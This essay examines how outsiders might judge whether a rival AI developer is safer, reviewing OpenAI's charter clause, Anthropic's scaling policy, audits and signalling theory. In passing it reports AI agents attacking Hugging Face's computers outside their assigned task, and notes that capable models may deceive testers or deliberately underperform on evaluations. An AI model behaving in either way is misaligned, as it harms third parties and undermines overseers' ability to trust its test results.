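# How to judge whether a rival AI developer is safer and deserves support or deference

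## The decision, who faces it, and what "safer" can mean

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known; others include Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Their models write software, carry out research and work for long stretches without supervision. Many people who build or study these models expect severe dangers from future, stronger ones. Criminals could use a model to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A developer could also lose control of a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it. The developers compete with one another and handle these dangers differently.

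A developer that believes a rival is safer could copy some of the rival's methods. A foundation or an investor with the same belief could support the rival with money, and a government could support it with contracts, computing power or political backing. Deference goes further than support. A developer defers when it slows its own work, accepts the rival's lead or stops competing because it judges the rival safer. Anyone deciding whether to support or defer to a developer needs to know exactly what that developer does better, and how much harm would follow if that judgment were wrong.

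The question became public in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and of SpaceX's AI business agreed, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

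### From copying to stepping aside

How confident a decision-maker should be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with the good a correct judgement would do. Let p be the probability that the other developer is safer in the way that matters, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the harm of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile in expectation when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). This threshold is about 9 percent if a mistake would do a tenth as much harm as a correct judgement would do good, and 90 percent if it would do nine times as much. A chance to reverse course early reduces C and so lowers the threshold.

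Copying a single practice from a rival requires little evidence and is easy to reverse. A developer that adopts a rival's test for dangerous knowledge of chemistry needs evidence that the test works, but doesn't need to judge the rival as a whole, and it can drop the test if it proves useless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is the recollection of an executive with a stake in the story, but the mechanism is plausible. He also concedes that a company's example has the most influence when the company leads the field, and that being ahead speeds the field up. A funder who backs a developer for its good example may therefore also help speed up the field.

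A grant or a contract is a bigger commitment. If the money pays for specific work, such as a study of how models deceive their testers, the funder mainly needs to know whether the recipient can do it. But a company can easily shift its own money between uses, so a grant that covers a safety team's salaries may free the same sum for building stronger models. The funder can decline to renew the grant but cannot recover what the company has spent. A government that has built its services around one developer's model will also need a long time to change supplier.

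Computing power, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models, is harder still to restrict to one purpose, because the same chips can test a model's safeguards or train its successor. Even a competitor may supply it, as SpaceX does under its lease to Anthropic. Ending a lease doesn't remove the models the tenant has already trained, so the supplier needs some idea of how the tenant would treat a model stronger than any it has now.

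A developer that slows down can speed up again, but it may never win back the customers, staff and research time it lost. Whether anyone is safer as a result depends on who gains the ground. If a careless third company gains it, the slowdown has made matters worse, so the developer has to judge the whole field and not just the rival it admires. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a plan that avoids part of this difficulty because everyone would slow at once. Developers in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and outside evaluators with nearly as much access as employees would check that each company kept its commitments. Each developer would need proof that the others were complying, but would not have to decide which of them was safest. ABC News listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from President Trump among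 the obstacles to such a joint slowdown.

Stepping aside means ceasing to compete, as OpenAI promises in its charter to do if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first. This requires the most proof, because a developer that has disbanded its research teams cannot quickly return if the other project disappoints. By then, that project will also have a longer lead and one fewer competitor to keep it in check.

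### Four things that "safer" can describe

People who call one developer safer than another often mean that its *present models behave better*, in that they refuse to help a poisoner, admit their mistakes and keep to the task. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that act through software tools with little supervision, attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was unrelated to their assigned task. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argued against treating this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Behaviour is the easiest of the four to observe, since anyone with access to a model can test it, but it can change with every new model.

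Others mean the *safeguards around the models*, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of accounts, and security that keeps thieves from copying the model itself. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens may be safe to sell if its filters work, but a thief who copies a well-behaved model can retrain it to behave badly. Claims about safeguards are hard to check from outside. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares developers' claims about protection against theft. It describes Google DeepMind's claim to a modest level of security as credible, though the company had not justified it, and xAI's claim to keep out motivated thieves as "very implausible" and also unexplained. These are one outsider's judgments. The essay also argues that if thieves can immediately take a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer cannot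 put safety first for long without risking that others overtake it.

A third sense concerns *how the organisation decides*, including who can stop a release, what evidence reaches that person, and whether employees can raise an alarm without losing their jobs. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers, and they found gaps even at the companies they rated highest. OpenAI's leadership could override its safety advisory group. Google DeepMind had not made clear which internal body could halt a release without its executives' agreement, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic had no independent audit. An organisation with poor controls can still produce a good model. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call the wrong conclusions people reach when they examine one component and treat it as the whole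 "abstraction errors". They add that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it, because staff may already be using it internally.

The remaining sense of "safer" is a forecast of *how the developer would act if its models were far more capable than today's*. Delay might hurt the company most then, and a mistake might do the most damage. Nobody can observe this conduct yet. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders can't test in advance whether it would reach that belief or act on it. Companies also rewrite their pledges. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

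The kind of safety that matters depends on the decision. A ministry buying a chatbot for its staff needs to know about the model and its safeguards. A supplier of computing power should care more about who makes decisions at the company. A developer considering whether to step aside needs to forecast how safe its rival will be in the future, and the good behaviour of a current model is weak evidence of that.

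A developer can lead in one respect and trail in another. In the Institute's grades, Alibaba Cloud beat Meta on current harms (C− to D−), which covers safety benchmarks and the record of incidents. Meta beat Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment (D+ to F) and governance (D+ to D−). Someone choosing between them for a customer-service product could therefore reasonably favor Alibaba Cloud, while someone asking which would notice a dangerous new ability in its own model could reasonably favor Meta. However, Meta answered the Institute's survey and Alibaba Cloud did not, which may partly explain the F.

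### Safer than its rivals, and safe enough

Calling a developer "safer" ranks it against other developers. Even the top-ranked developer can pose far more risk than the fixed limit it would have to meet to be "safe enough."

Suppose developer X has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and developer Y has a 5 percent chance, and the two chances are independent. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5 percent. If X steps aside for Y, the chance falls by almost two thirds, to 5 percent, which is still far higher than the risk people accept when they fly. This calculation also assumes that Y takes the same care after X has gone. Y might take more care because it no longer has a competitor close behind, or less because it has lost a reason to prove itself.

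Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that people do not tolerate crashes of commercial aircraft but do tolerate significant failures of AI. Passengers expect every airline to meet the safety standard, and an airline that crashed half as often as its worst competitor would still lose its licence.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded developers against absolute standards, and the best overall grade was a C+. No developer received more than a D+ for existential safety, which means readiness for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risks of such AI "sensible but entirely inadequate", which fits a company that ranks first but still falls short of the standard. Another panelist warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives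 when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. Amodei is more hopeful and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. If he is right, some developer could meet the absolute standard, but it would have to show this directly, because a favourable comparison with its competitors would not be enough.

Whether a developer should be judged against its rivals or against a fixed standard of safety depends on the alternatives. If someone will certainly build a more powerful model and the only open question is who, relative safety is what counts, and a funder may sensibly back the least dangerous candidate. If governments could stop or delay all the candidates, even the least dangerous one may be too dangerous to back. A developer can also be safe enough without being the safest, in which case a slightly safer rival gives it little reason to stand down.

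### Frameworks, evaluations and audits

Most evidence about developers comes in a few standard forms. One is the *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set out when the company would test its models, what protections it would add as dangerous abilities appeared, and under what conditions it would halt development or release because those protections were inadequate. The companies also said they intended to explore outside oversight. A framework is a plan that the company can revise.

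A *model evaluation* is a test in which testers give a model tasks and measure what it does. Some evaluations test what the model is able to do, such as whether it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a web browser. Others test what it tends to do, such as whether it lies when lying would get it a better score. Results on ability tests depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model is harmless, or that the testers did not try hard. Some developers therefore also test a version they have trained to be helpful without refusing anything.

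Developers report many of these results in a system card, a technical document that describes a model's abilities, tests, limitations and protections. Reviewing the card is different from testing the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It judges how open and checkable the documents are, but does not test the models.

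In a *third-party audit*, as Brundage and colleagues define it, independent experts use non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with a relevant standard. The audit combines verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true (such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used), with evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation.

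The label "independent" on an evaluation report means little without further detail. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the type and level of their access to the models. Readers of such a report cannot tell whether the auditors spent a week with the public product or a month inside the company.

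### Why outsiders see less than the developer

Brundage and colleagues expect information from inside the companies to become more important over time. A developer may use a dangerous model only internally, or give chosen customers a version with fewer guardrails, and tests of the public product would miss both. It may also withhold details of a risk so that criminals cannot use them. As systems grow more complex, with several models working on one problem, it becomes harder to tell from the final answer how the system reached it. A capable model may also deceive its testers or deliberately do badly on tests.

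Commercial interest also limits what outsiders can learn about a developer's safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Both reasons are respectable, but a company with something to hide could give the same ones, and outsiders could not tell the difference. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice, cannot assess what developers spend on protecting their models from theft, and has to assume official reports are truthful.

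A developer's published evidence may not be enough to support its conclusion, even when the conclusion is sound. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from models automating AI research was very low. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. It came to agree because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

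An evaluator with inside access learns more than it can share with the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential material on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other AI developers. On this reasoning, it most needs to keep the evidence from rivals, including any that want to judge whether it deserves deference. Even with access, researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about the removed material, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

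All three kinds of decision-maker are badly placed to judge a developer's safety, but a rival developer is the worst placed. A government can require disclosure by law, and a funder can make it a condition of funding. A rival has to rely on what the other company chooses to show, or on an evaluator both companies trust.

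## What developers have promised to do if a rival is safe

OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. Anthropic promised in 2026 to match a careful rival's precautions and, in some circumstances, to delay its own models until it had done so. How far each written promise binds the company depends on what other developers do. Anyone relying on one needs to know what would trigger it and who decides whether that has happened.

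### OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

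OpenAI defined AGI but didn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", its terms for the other project. A "value-aligned" project might be one that wants AGI to benefit everyone, as OpenAI says it does, but any developer can claim that. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and a company can care about safety and still run filters that fail. OpenAI also didn't say who would estimate the other project's chance of success, whether assistance meant staff, money or computing power, or what it would do if the project became careless once it had no serious competitor.

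The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that keeps this commitment will probably be among the leaders when the clause applies, and its investors, customers and staff will have something to lose if it stops competing.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles without the clause. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the statement with the 2018 charter and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. OpenAI now notes how much its influence has grown and promises to be open about when and how its principles change. It also expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". It could do all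 of this without giving up anything to a rival. The charter is still on OpenAI's website with the clause in it, and Desmarais mentions no announcement withdrawing it. OpenAI's intentions are therefore unclear, but a rival would be unwise to count on its help.

In the same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made what amounts to an argument against the clause. According to Desmarais, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" about it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. If every leading developer stopped to help one project, that project would have the ring. This is a serious objection to deferring to any developer. It would be weaker if the developers who stopped gained a say in how the remaining project was run, which the charter's case-by-case agreements could have arranged.

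Some people think the clause already obliges OpenAI to help Anthropic. *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, a 2026 item on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, argues that OpenAI has met the clause's conditions and should stop competing. It cites Altman's forecasts, which now put AGI roughly two years away, and leaderboards that rank OpenAI's flagship models below Anthropic's and Google's.

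This argument moves too quickly from a forecast about AGI to a forecast about one company. The charter's example concerns a particular project's chance of success, and each company's chance could be below 50 percent even if there is a 60 percent chance that somebody builds AGI within two years. Leaderboards compare models on today's tasks, so they give only a rough idea of who is closest to AGI. The argument also places two companies above OpenAI, and the charter has no rule for choosing which of them to help. Nobody has shown that either company is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" as OpenAI uses those terms, because OpenAI never explained what it meant by them.

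OpenAI could add that it offered the two-year figure only as an example of what "might" trigger the clause. That is a fair reading, but it leaves the promise with little content. If OpenAI can always decide that the clause has not been triggered, a rival has no reason to expect it to behave differently from a company that never made the promise.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's promises to rivals in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), are narrower than OpenAI's of 2018. Anthropic does not offer to stop competing or to assist anyone. Appendix A of version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, lists commitments for three situations.

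| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a "highly capable" model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors at that level have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor who has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of the same kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does | Anthropic compares "as far as we can tell"; one careless competitor removes the obligation |
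| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic about the same or less | To make a significant effort to match or beat it | Anthropic need not delay anything |

Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable". Anthropic will apply it when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as two ordinary years of progress in one year. For example, if the effective scale of training, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

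Under its July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, keeping overall progress constant. Its reason is that this trend might continue. AI could therefore do much of a company's research before either promise to delay took effect. The promise to match a single better safeguard has no such threshold and applies to any model.

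The condition that *all* competitors be careful is hard to meet. If Anthropic had four close competitors, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, there would be about a 41 percent chance that all four could. Anthropic would also need evidence about each of them, and developers withhold much of the information an outsider would want.

The appendix contains no promise for a close race in which some rivals have weak safeguards, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't commit to pausing in those cases.

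Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence suffices. It acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions about risk and release. If the argument for going ahead rests largely on the dangers that other developers pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its mission, must also approve the company's written risk report.

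Outside reviewers have a smaller role. The policy requires an external review of a risk report if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not assess whether it reached the right answer. A rival that believed it had met Anthropic's standard could publish its case but would have nobody to appeal to if Anthropic disagreed.

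### Why Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development or release if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the matching safeguards were not ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund trace what happened to that commitment.

The commitment always had an exception. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was pushing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, of October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

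Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy began with demanding safeguards for future models, which the company could relax if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Version 3, of February 24, 2026, begins with less demanding safeguards, and Anthropic will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic moved protection against theft by governments, for instance, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguard already in place, though the Future of Life Institute's reviewers included it among the developers that had weakened their promises to pause.

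Anthropic (2026) wrote in announcing the change that the thresholds had proved less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high either, and stronger models came out before the studies were finished. American politics had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards future models would need. The research organisation RAND had described its own highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible".

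Anthropic's main argument is that total risk could rise if a careful developer paused while others carried on, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended this reasoning at length.

The argument succeeds only if the careful developer's pause makes its rivals more dangerous. Let *a* be the chance that the careful developer causes a catastrophe if it continues, *r* the chance that its rivals do, and *r′* the rivals' chance if the careful developer pauses. If the catastrophes are independent events, the pause raises total risk only when *r′* > *r* + *a*(1 − *r*). If *a* is 5 percent and *r* is 10 percent, the rivals' chance would have to rise above 14.5 percent, an increase of almost half.

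A rise that large is possible if the rivals had been using the careful developer's safety research, or if governments had been following its advice. But the rivals might also slow down with one fewer competitor, which would lower *r′*. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of either effect. The argument also weakens as the careful developer's own models become more dangerous, because a larger *a* means the rivals would have to get worse by a larger amount.

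Anthropic also changed the policy because the old one gave it an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration would bring heavy burdens or even a pause. The new policy doesn't remove this incentive completely, because Anthropic still has to conclude that a model is highly capable before its commitment to delay applies.

The most obvious criticism is that every developer can now use the others' inaction to justify its own. If two developers start with weak safeguards and each promises to strengthen them when the other does, both can keep their word indefinitely without strengthening anything. Under the older approach, two developers that started with strong safeguards would have kept them until one weakened its own. Williams and Freund fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse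 to weaken their commitments without offering more openness in return.

If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk, and it goes ahead partly because rivals would create that risk anyway, it must describe in its risk report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would attract as much attention as a pause, but they came to view the new policy fairly favourably. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They add that a company that blames a collective problem should be pressing harder for regulation.

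### OpenAI's clause for a careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the opposite situation, in which a rival is *less* careful. It addresses the dangers of models that could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. It rates a model's capability as "High" if the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if the model could open up a new route. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

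If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own required safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" the release. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

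The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is weak when the rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could drop many of its own and still meet it. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but each developer would apply such a test only to its own adjustment. If four developers each made a change that added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each might honestly call its contribution small, even though together they added about four points.

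OpenAI also makes this judgement internally, and no outsider has to agree that the rival was careless. The company's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews other developers' releases and the public evidence about their safeguards. The group then makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

If both companies apply their policies in good faith, OpenAI may have grounds to relax its safeguards well before Anthropic has grounds to tighten its own, because OpenAI's clause would probably be easier to trigger than Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors. Anyone with access to a public model can try to get dangerous help from it, and a few successes may be enough to show that its filters are poor. Showing that a developer has contained catastrophic risk requires evidence about its security,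 its internal use of models and its training.

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and a forthcoming system called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said it had paused some training and research and was still holding off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Axios did not report whether the new version would keep the clause about careless rivals.

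### Proposals for mutual limits in autumn 2026

By the autumn, leaders of both companies were proposing limits on every leading developer. Amodei's September proposal for a joint slowdown has three steps. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, admitting the outside assessors, whom Amodei calls embedded evaluators. The second step contains the limits on speed, and Amodei warned that some forms of the coordination they require were legally difficult and would need government support. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not intend the slowdown to halt training or technical progress.

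The embedded evaluators would partly solve the problem of who judges, but somebody would still have to set the standard they applied. In September Amodei gave that job to the companies, with help from governments. In November he proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that taking Amodei's warnings seriously means trusting him with less power. Karpf's objection to self-regulation applies most clearly to standards companies write themselves, and less clearly to legislation, even if a chief executive suggested it. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, in supporting the September plan, backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared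 standards, but said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation.

OpenAI made its own proposal in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower value means better predictions. For each word or piece of a word in a test text, researchers record the probability *p* the model gave to what actually came next. The loss is the average of −log *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

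Pachocki published OpenAI's record on perplexity, although he acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for doing so anyway and called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman set out a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also defend competition, partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. Their proposal would keep developers competing within common limits, whereas the 2018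 charter would have had OpenAI stop competing.

Altman and Brockman call for "evolving" limits. Downes (2026), in a commentary that borrows their title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is close to the truth if each company decides for itself when a limit may move, but too harsh if somebody independent decides. The two principles that Downes quotes from the proposal do not settle who would decide.

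A limit on perplexity would also leave much of AI progress unaffected. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast open-weight models, which anyone can download, improve when their perplexity stays the same. At fixed perplexity, their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, especially once a cap had pushed companies to look for improvements elsewhere.

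Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that loss is easy to game and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

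Kaplan's objections concern how to measure a model's capability. A better measure would not show whether a rival's safeguards are adequate. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, developers could individually adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. An outsider could tell from loss figures that a company had reached a limit, but would need separate evidence about the company's monitoring to judge whether it was ready to cross that limit.

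## Theory: when a sign of safety can be believed, and when stepping aside pays

A developer that wants money, contracts or deference gains from looking careful even if it isn't. Economists call attempts to prove a hidden quality *signalling*. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) analysed it for employers who can't tell in advance which applicants will work well. He concluded that a signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if the bad ones need more money, time or effort to send it. The same condition applies to an AI developer's signs of safety.

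### Signals a careless developer would not copy

In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another group is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. If the employer requires 1.5 units, less productive workers don't study, because they would spend 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, while more productive workers do, because they would spend only 0.75. The employer can then tell the groups apart, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If the requirement fell below 1 unit, both groups would study and the employer could no longer use education to tell them apart.

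Publishing a safety policy usually fails Spence's condition, because writing one is about as easy for a careless company as for a careful one. A policy is a greater burden to the careless company only if breaking it leads to lawsuits, lost customers or resignations. Vague wording and the freedom to revise the policy remove most of that extra burden. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper on models that anyone can download, concedes that developers may disclose selectively. It proposes requiring a model's documentation to agree with its usage policy and licence, which would make selective disclosure harder to sustain.

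Admitting an auditor who is free to publish bad results comes closer to meeting the condition. Suppose an auditor passes 80 percent of careful developers and 30 percent of careless ones, and that a developer gains 10 from a published pass and loses 10 from a published failure. On average, a careful developer gains 6 by inviting the auditor (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) and a careless one loses 4, so only the careful one invites the auditor. If developers could block bad reports, they would lose nothing by failing, so the careless developer would expect to gain 3 and both would invite the auditor. The example also assumes that the auditor reports honestly, which is less certain when the developer pays the auditor's fee.

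Delaying a profitable release can also distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Both lose revenue, but only the careful one sees a benefit in waiting, because it takes the danger seriously. However, a company with plenty of money can afford to wait, and one whose model doesn't work yet gives up nothing by waiting, so outsiders could mistake wealth or technical trouble for caution. To judge a delay, they need to know what the company gave up, but the company usually decides which delays to announce and how to explain them.

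A developer's silence can be informative too. If customers assume the worst about any seller who discloses nothing, the best seller will disclose, then the second best, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Economists call this "unraveling", and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why it often fails. One reason is that some sellers don't know their own quality, so bad sellers can hide among them. AI developers are often in this position, because they can't reliably measure how dangerous their own models are. A developer that publishes no test for some danger may have found something alarming, or may not have tested for it at all.

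CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classifies costly signals by when the sender pays. A company *ties its hands* when it makes a public promise that would be expensive to break. It pays a *sunk cost* when it builds a testing facility, and *installment costs* when it accepts continuing checks on its systems. A *reducible cost* is one it pays at the start but can recover through its later behaviour.

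Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asked which of these could convince other countries that the United States wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concluded that sunk and installment costs work badly when the prize is enormous, because an aggressive state gains more from its rivals' trust than a restrained one does. The same could happen among developers. If trust is worth 10 to a careful developer and 100 to a careless one that plans to exploit its lead, a sunk cost of 20 will deter the careful developer but not the careless one.

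Patell and Guest considered reducible costs more promising. For example, a state could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. The assets would have to be worth more than the state could gain by doing so, and a sum that is large today might look trivial to whoever controlled powerful AI. Intentions can also change, because leaders leave and those who stay may want different things once they have overwhelming power. These problems are milder for a company than for a dominant state, but only while governments and courts can still punish the company.

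### How far each piece of evidence should move a judgement

The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a careful developer would produce the signal divided by the probability that a careless one would. To update the probability that a developer is careful, one converts it to odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

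The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often careful and careless developers publish policies or pass audits. A funder initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer is careful, or odds of 1 to 1. The developer publishes a safety policy, as 90 percent of careful developers and 70 percent of careless ones would. It then submits to an audit that 80 percent of careful developers and 30 percent of careless ones would pass.

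| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 50% |
| It publishes a policy | 0.90 / 0.70 = 1.29 | 56% |
| It publishes a policy and passes the audit | 1.29 × (0.80 / 0.30) = 3.43 | 77% |
| It publishes a policy and fails the audit | 1.29 × (0.20 / 0.70) = 0.37 | 27% |

The policy barely changes the funder's belief because most careless developers would publish one too. A refusal to publish would have been much stronger evidence. Ten percent of careful developers would refuse and 30 percent of careless ones would, so the funder's belief that the developer is careful would have fallen to 25 percent. If a law required every developer to publish a policy, publishing one would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the funder would have to look at what the policy said.

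How much a published pass tells the funder also depends on who controls publication. Suppose the developer could commission three independent audits and publish only the best result. A careless developer would then have a 66 percent chance of at least one pass, and a careful one a 99 percent chance. The likelihood ratio of a published pass would fall from 2.67 to 1.51, and the funder's belief that the developer is careful would rise to only 66 percent, instead of 77 percent.

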